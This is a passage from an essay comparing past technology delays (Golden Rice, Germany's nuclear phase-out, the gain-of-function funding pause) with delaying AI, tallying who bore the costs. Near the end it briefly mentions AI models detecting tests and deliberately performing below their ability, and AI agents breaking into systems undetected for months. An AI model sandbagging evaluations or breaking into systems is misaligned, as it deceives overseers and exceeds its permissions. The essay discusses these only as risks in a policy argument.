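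Only the second figure measures harm. The $199 million is an estimate of how strong the fears must have been if fear explains the delay, and is not evidence of whether the rice was dangerous.

The estimate of harm depends heavily on when the rice was ready. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems*, an opinion piece, counts the losses from 2002 and says that only regulatory approval was missing. But the first version had only 1.6 micrograms of carotenoids (pigments that include beta-carotene) per gram of rice. A later version, published in 2005, had up to 37, according to *From disagreements to dialogue*, which still described the rice as under development in 2018. If a useful version could not have reached farmers until five years after the economists' starting date, and the losses were spread evenly over the decade, regulation would still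 account for about 700,000 of the lost years.

Critics also doubted that the rice would work. *Genetically Modified Plants* describes a calculation by the Indian campaigner Vandana Shiva that 100 grams of the rice supply only 4.4% of an adult's daily vitamin A. This was a strong objection to the first version of the rice. The second version has 23 times as much carotenoid, so the same calculation gives about 100% and the objection is now weak, although storage and cooking may destroy some of the vitamin and the body needs fat to absorb it. In the meantime, plant breeders released hundreds of conventional crop varieties with extra nutrients, and children who ate those would have lost less from the delay.

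In April 2024 a Philippine court revoked the permit to grow Golden Rice commercially until government agencies submitted proof that it was safe. Regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already judged the rice safe to eat, but the court pointed to "conflicting scientific views". If disagreement is enough to justify waiting, opponents can prolong a delay by continuing to disagree. There is little sign that the work moved to less careful countries, and *Processes for regulating genetically modified and gene edited plants* reports that several other Asian countries are considering approval. Poor children suffered most from the delay. The rice did improve in that time, but through ordinary development that approval would not have stopped.

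### Germany's nuclear phase-out

After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany immediately shut almost half its nuclear power stations and decided to close the rest by 2022. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated how the electricity system would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal-fired power and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost to society of about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of this cost came from deaths from air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes their figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year, which implies that they valued each death at $7.6 million or more.

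The journal version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis et al., 2022), puts the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, down from an earlier estimate worth nearly €11 billion. The size of the loss is therefore quite uncertain. The economists still concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

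Suppose an accident would cost €500 billion. To justify losing €3 billion to €8 billion a year, the closures would have to prevent an accident that would otherwise happen about once every 60 to 170 years. If an accident cost ten times as much, preventing one every 600 to 1,700 years would be enough.

People who breathed the extra coal smoke bore most of the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out. Customers also paid more for electricity, while most producers earned higher profits, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*. Germany imported more power, so some of the generation moved abroad.

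Germany's nuclear phase-out was meant to be permanent, not a pause until safer reactors existed. It is therefore good evidence that giving up a technology can kill people, but not evidence about whether waiting leads to safer methods. The closest parallel in AI would be switching off models that people already rely on. The harm came largely from the power sources that replaced the reactors, and far fewer people would have died if Germany had used wind and solar power instead.

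### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research here means altering a virus so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease. Scientists do this to learn which natural viruses might start a pandemic, but an altered virus could start one if it escaped. In 2011 the US government reviewed experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people it was known to have infected. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, recounts that 39 scientists agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, and they ended up waiting a year.

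In 2014, US government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. That October, the government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. Agencies could make exceptions for urgently necessary work.

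The funding pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, which took 38 months. Officials commissioned a risk-benefit analysis, the National Academies held two symposia, and an advisory board of scientists recommended a review system. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted such a system and lifted the pause on its own funding. Officials above the agency proposing to fund a project would consider whether the altered virus could plausibly cause a future pandemic, whether the benefits justified the risk, and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question.

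These are better rules for choosing experiments, rather than better ways to contain a virus. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, finds a gap in the rule about safer experiments, because a very different experiment may serve the same purpose. For example, vaccine research might protect as many people as research on how a virus could mutate, even though it answers a different question.

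The department reviewed only four projects in the next seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous part of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might produce such viruses. Either many of them misunderstood the category or most of the research escaped review. Either way, the three years of deliberation seem to have achieved less than the organisers had hoped.

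The pause never applied to privately funded work, and nobody seems to know how much research moved there or abroad. The NIH decided that neither the pause nor the later rules covered coronavirus experiments it funded in Wuhan, but critics disagreed. The NIH says those experiments could not have produced the virus that causes Covid-19. The visible harm fell on researchers whose projects were frozen. Patients may also have been harmed if that work would have led to better vaccines, but there is no good estimate of that harm or of the danger avoided.

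### What the delays had in common

| | Recombinant DNA | Golden Rice | German nuclear power | Gain-of-function research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition for ending | Agreement on safeguards | Proof of safety, without an agreed standard | None | A new government policy |
| Safer methods | Containment rules, later weakened bacteria | None due to the delay | None | A review system that handled few projects |
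| Who bore the cost | Researchers | Children lacking vitamin A | People near coal pollution, electricity customers | Researchers, possibly patients |
| Work elsewhere | Little during the pause | Little sign of it | More imported electricity | Unknown |
| Certainty about the cost | Probably small, but nobody has measured it | Large but disputed | Fairly sure that it was large, less sure how large | Very low |

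Every delay caused losses, which in two cases probably included many lives. But the pause on recombinant DNA also produced useful safeguards, because the organisers gave groups of experts the job of proposing them before a fixed meeting. If AI were delayed and nobody had that job, the delay would cause losses without producing safer methods.

The most harmful delays stopped products that could have helped people immediately. The 1974 pause stopped early research, and Berg and Singer note that useful products took longer than scientists had predicted anyway, with steady growth only from the mid-1980s. Delaying strong AI would be more like the 1974 pause if AI's medical benefits took many years to arrive, and more like delaying Golden Rice if they came soon after launch.

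### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI is changing much faster than these technologies did. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months, it grows about 43-fold in 38 months, the time it took to replace the gain-of-function pause with a policy. If development continued during a review that long, the resulting rules would be for models long out of date. Stopping development would give reviewers more time, but more would be lost to the delay.

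The biologists of 1974 also had less to lose by stopping than AI developers do. Hardly anyone had a product to sell yet, and the NIH could enforce its rules by withholding funding. Fewer organisations can build frontier models than could splice genes, which makes them easier to watch, but they have investors, customers and rival governments to satisfy. Yi's account of the insulin race suggests that restraint gets harder once a discovery is worth a lot of money. The enzyme supplier's condition is a more hopeful precedent, because AI developers likewise depend on a few suppliers for their advanced chips.

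Making research safe was easier in biology than it is in AI. Researchers could make a bacterium less able to survive outside the laboratory while keeping its ability to copy genes. An AI model's useful and dangerous abilities are much harder to separate, and a model, unlike a bacterium, may detect a test and perform below its full ability.

The worst outcome of strong AI is also much worse than that of nuclear power. On a simple count of lives, a policy that caused 1,100 extra deaths a year, as estimated for Germany, would be worthwhile if each year it cut the chance of human extinction by one in seven million. This reasoning didn't apply to Germany, because a nuclear accident there could not have killed everyone. A delay of strong AI would have to cut the risk by far more, because it might lead to tens of millions of deaths a year.

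### Disasters that never happened

When a delay prevents a disaster, nobody sees the disaster, so the delay looks like a waste. Suppose 100 new technologies each have a 2% chance of killing ten million people. Delaying any one of them causes 50,000 deaths but removes the danger. Delaying all 100 causes five million deaths and prevents 20 million on average. A historian would later find 50,000 deaths from every delay and no disasters, and might conclude that all 100 delays were mistakes.

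Nobody can name the children whom Golden Rice would have saved, but economists can estimate their number from known rates of disease. They have no such rates for disasters that have never happened, so studies of past delays tend to measure the harm from delay better than the benefits. A list of famous delays also leaves out technologies that people should have delayed but did not. Berg and Singer observe that governments sometimes regulate environmental hazards only after dramatic harm.

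This bias is more serious in some cases than in others. Millions of recombinant DNA experiments without an incident are strong evidence that the technique was fairly safe all along, but the absence of incidents after only four reviewed gain-of-function projects provides little evidence about the risk.

Near misses leave a record, so they are better evidence for delay than years without a catastrophe, which might have passed safely anyway. In 1973 smallpox escaped from a London laboratory and killed two people, and the American accidents of 2014 showed that even leading laboratories made serious mistakes. The break-ins by AI agents are also near misses, but they are evidence only if somebody finds them, and Anthropic took seven months to discover one of its own.
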